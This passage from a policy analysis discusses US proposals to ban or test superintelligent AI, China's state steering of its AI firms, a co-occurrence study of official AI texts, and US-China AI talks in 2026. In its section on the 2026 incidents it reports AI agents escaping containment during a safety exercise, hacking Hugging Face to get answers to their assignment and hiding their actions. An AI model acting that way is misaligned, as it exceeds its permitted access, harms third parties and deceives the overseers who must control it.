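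The government might have a harder time finding staff. It pays far less than frontier AI companies, and a ban would narrow that gap only by eliminating the private jobs. Researchers could also move abroad or work on permitted models. Many are foreign citizens who could not easily get clearance for a secret project, and some who supported the ban would refuse on principle to join.

If a ban passed, the largest obstacle to a state project would be a lack of political will. Congress would have to vote to build superintelligence just after outlawing it because nobody could control it. Legislators might do that if they thought a rival country was close to building it. Sanders and Casar call for international agreements and export controls, which would address this main motive for a state project, but other countries might not agree.

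Testing rules could give the state more control over AI than an outright ban would, and taking that control would require less of a change of mind. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department might already hold copies of the companies' model weights, so it would not have to repeat their most expensive training runs. It could start by using a model for its own research, which no legislator would have to describe as nationalization.

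### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. Lawmakers could easily have used that summer's incidents to argue that private companies could not be trusted with such systems and that the government should run them instead.

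Lawmakers mostly asked for rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said she wanted such incidents made public. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia spoke of a "four-alarm fire" and called the FRONTIER Act a first step. Sanders and Casar cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced their proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

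In September, Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Semafor. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the attack, also asked Congress for national safety legislation. Sanders invited senators to a closed session with Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

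This is good evidence against the second route, because the lawmakers had a frightening event and a culprit but still preferred to restrain companies rather than replace them. Their measures would put the government in the first two stages of state control, visibility and conditional permission, and the FRONTIER Act would do so through published rules. Even Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, responded to the danger of superintelligence by trying to stop anyone from building it.

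The evidence has limits. Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a draft in June, before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents strengthened the case for their bill but did not inspire it. The incidents were also accidents at American companies, and an attack by another country's AI might have led the same people to ask for a weapon instead. And the administration had taken more control than Congress had, restricting Fable 5 without any new law and setting up its voluntary reviews by executive order.

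Congress had enacted none of the bills by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on that bill after it was referred to committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Every unfinished bill expires then, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, which should help it, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Casar has said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the new Congress.

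The sponsors could cover federal agencies by adding a few words when they rewrite their bills. The jobs section of Blackburn's draft already includes federal agencies among the organizations that must report layoffs caused by AI. A superintelligence ban that covered the Pentagon would be just as easy to write, but much harder to pass and enforce, because inspectors would need access to classified laboratories.

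## China's control of its AI companies and its reading of American warnings

The Chinese government had wide powers over technology companies well before the extinction statement of 2023, so China shows how a state can gain control of AI largely without warnings of catastrophe. Some critics think American warnings alarm officials in both countries, and that each government then tightens its control in response to the other.

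### Steering without ownership

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies that compete hard with each other. The Cairo Review calls the government's approach to them "state steering".

China steers its AI companies partly through regulation. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, began an ambitious program to rein in companies' algorithms, according to *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies now have to register models with the authorities and meet detailed technical standards, which are meant partly to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Registration lets officials see and influence what companies offer.

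Officials also influence what companies can buy and sell. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises are important customers, and can favor developers whose products fit official plans. China's latest five-year plan provides for public purchasing and leasing of computing power and for a national system to monitor and allocate it. Officials could use such a system to direct scarce chips to the projects they prefer. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pressed them to invest in computing and work with AI developers. The Communist Party also has its own channels of influence in companies, so officials can often get what they want without a formal order.

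Some of this control comes from outside the central government. Wu (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, found that local governments have played a pivotal role in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy. Wu also found that technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators in both China and the United States.

With this much influence, the government has little to gain from seizing a company and could lose a lot. The Cairo Review argues that the best Chinese developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and freedom to try new designs. If the state took one over, its best researchers might leave and the rest might work more slowly under bureaucratic supervision. Extra chips might not make up for that. Chinese policy documents emphasize better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes, which suggests that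 officials know talent is a constraint.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a model caused a serious accident, a crisis broke out over Taiwan, American companies crossed a dangerous capability threshold first, or Chinese companies moved their computing out of the state's reach. Even then, by its account, officials would probably try tighter licensing and compulsory access to models before taking ownership.

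The United States may have gone further than China in using its AI companies for military and intelligence work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the US National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos within weeks of its announcement. But China publishes much less about its military contracts, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that such work is rare there.

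### A government that gives the warnings

In the American cases, scientists and company heads gave the warnings, and officials were the audience that mattered. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) found that China's central government itself was presenting AI as a security issue, trying to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

Zeng attributes this to old anxieties about China's technological weakness and to the regime's concern for its own security, both sharpened by great-power rivalry. This is securitization on behalf of the nation, with no obvious concern for humanity as a whole. Zeng thinks it helps convince people at home but could also turn Chinese AI inward and damage the industry it is meant to strengthen.

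Securitization also seems to serve a different purpose in China. Chinese leaders needed effort from their audience, such as local investment and research, and talk of national danger was a way to get it. They hardly needed the audience's permission for extraordinary measures, because ordinary politics put few limits on how they dealt with companies.

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the Chinese government a new reason for alarm. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), its success made people in China worry about falling behind and about threats to official ideology and the regime. The government responded by regulating generative AI and pushing Chinese developers to advance. The success of one of them, DeepSeek, then made Americans anxious. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to make itself safer make the other feel less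 safe. ChatGPT's success was enough to start this one, even without warnings that the product might end the world.

### Comparing the official texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why the European Union, the United States and China all talk about AI safety but regulate so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then mapped which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 terms.

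To measure how closely two terms *x* and *y* are associated, they used a score called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] / −log₂P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose each term is in one window out of 16. By chance, both would be in one out of 256. If both are actually in one out of 32, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

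Guo and Zhang also counted how many other terms each term was linked to, and measured each term's influence by giving more weight to links with well-connected terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Most influential term | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Term most closely associated with safety | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

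They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call the result "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things, so agreeing on the words does not produce compatible rules. If they are right, a government that accepts a warning about AI will mostly respond through the institutions it already has, and the same warning could lead the EU to certify AI products and China to supervise content more closely.

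The evidence for this is uneven. Because the windows overlap, a single mention can fall into 15 of them. "Robustness" occurs in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests that the main American finding about safety is based on one mention. By the same calculation, "stability" appears about nine times in the Chinese texts, while "health" appears 83 times in the European ones. *Anquan* also means both safety and security in ordinary Chinese, so some of the blending of these meanings comes from the language rather than from policy.

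Guo and Zhang go further and argue that the three governments aren't competing over a single asset, because each is governing something different. That doesn't follow, since two governments can regulate chatbots on entirely different principles and still want the same chips and the same military advantage.

### How Chinese analysts interpret American AI

The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing assumes American AI companies and the US government are already closely linked, Chinese analysts can interpret an executive's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons as a signal of what the US government intends. Other events, such as a former director of the National Security Agency joining OpenAI's board, would seem to confirm that AI was becoming an American weapons project. It also reports that Chinese analysts regard the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's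 values override national security.

This is a Western account of Chinese opinion, and it doesn't name any Chinese analysts. It is plausible, since people who live under a government that steers its companies may well assume that other governments do the same. But it needs support from Chinese writers.

In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng studied 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with the words "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and overall they named it more often than all other countries combined.

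Chinese interest in AI grew quickly after two American initiatives. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many of them took as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy. China issued its own national plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American reports.

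Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in early 2016, also made a deep impression. It had no military purpose, but the most cited of the 140 articles was about its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote that year, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Two other writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring confusion and disorder, but few of the articles were as cautious.

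Chinese strategists therefore treat American behavior as a signal and sometimes copy it. But the signals in Zeng's study were government strategies and technical successes, not warnings of catastrophe. The articles in the study end in 2022, before the recent nuclear comparisons, and do not represent the Chinese military's official position.

A later Chinese article follows a similar pattern. *A Reshaped World?*, by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao University, considers what ChatGPT meant for China's security. Huang and Yao argued that ChatGPT would reshape the global balance of power, and stressed that leadership in AI would affect productivity, control of information and the power to set standards. They worried about what American AI could do for the United States. None of this shows that an American executive's warning convinced anyone in China that a weapons program existed.

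Americans also misjudge China. The Cairo Review reports that many analysts in Washington think Chinese developers are already effectively nationalized, which overlooks how much the government relies on private competition. Zeng found that while Americans often claimed China had overtaken them, Chinese strategists admired the American lead and wrote mostly about catching up. Each side thus had a reason to hurry that would have surprised the other. Such mistakes make it harder to build the trust that "The Manhattan Trap" proposed as an alternative to racing.

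Some governments publicly suspect that talk of safety conceals a wish to keep technology from others. In September 2026 Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organization, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets this as partly a criticism of American limits on chip exports. This complaint about trade and access is milder than the accusation that Americans are building a weapon.

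### The talks of 2026

Alarm about AI also gave the two governments something to discuss. The Cairo Review reports that an AI dialogue was under consideration when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, mainly because of Mythos. They signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting their first dialogue on AI. Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system that same week, but judging by Roytburg's chronology, Bessent had probably made his proposal by then, so Amodei's speech is unlikely to have prompted it.

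On September 26, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The published record was brief. China's version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists eight points for the whole visit, including trade, Iran and the two countries' alliance in the Second World War.

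Trump was much less cooperative in public. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump still opposed global rules. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

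Very little of this is in writing. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention military uses. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent's and Xi's phrases also differ in scope. A human can approve every air strike while AI does things elsewhere that nobody intended, and a Chinese official who talks about controlling AI may be thinking partly of what chatbots tell the public. Guo and Zhang's argument about shared words fits this case well.

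The US and China remained rivals despite the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Still, two governments would be unlikely to set up a channel for AI incidents unless officials on both sides expected incidents. That summer's break-ins by AI agents had given them good reason to expect more, regardless of any warnings.

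### Whether warnings led to control in China

The warning that mattered most in China came from the central government and concerned dangers to the nation and the regime. Some Chinese experts have also warned about dangers to humanity. Chinese professors signed the extinction statement, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how experts worried about frontier AI helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association.

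Chinese officials plainly accepted that falling behind in AI would be dangerous for China, but it is much less certain that they accepted the warnings about AI's danger to humanity. Xi's remarks on human control suggest some concern. However, he made them at summits where, as Roytburg points out, they helped Beijing look like the responsible party, and little is public about what officials said privately.

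The Chinese state has reached the first two stages of control, visibility and conditional permission, and has partly reached the third through state-owned partners and its influence over computing power. The companies remain private, but officials routinely steer them toward the state's own purposes, so China fits the definition of soft nationalization better than anything in the United States does.

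The Chinese government would almost certainly have done all this without the warnings. Its national AI plan, which already covered military uses, dates from 2017, and its program to control algorithms dates from 2021. The desire to prevent political dissent was enough to motivate much of the regulation. Warnings of catastrophe may have influenced later details, such as the current five-year plan's provisions on managing AI risks, but American technical progress seems to have influenced policy far more.

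China's experience is weak evidence of how much warnings matter in countries where the state has less power to begin with. Chinese officials did not need an emergency to justify supervising a private company. American officials have to answer to courts and Congress, so a warning that helps them justify intervention could matter more in the United States than it did in China.
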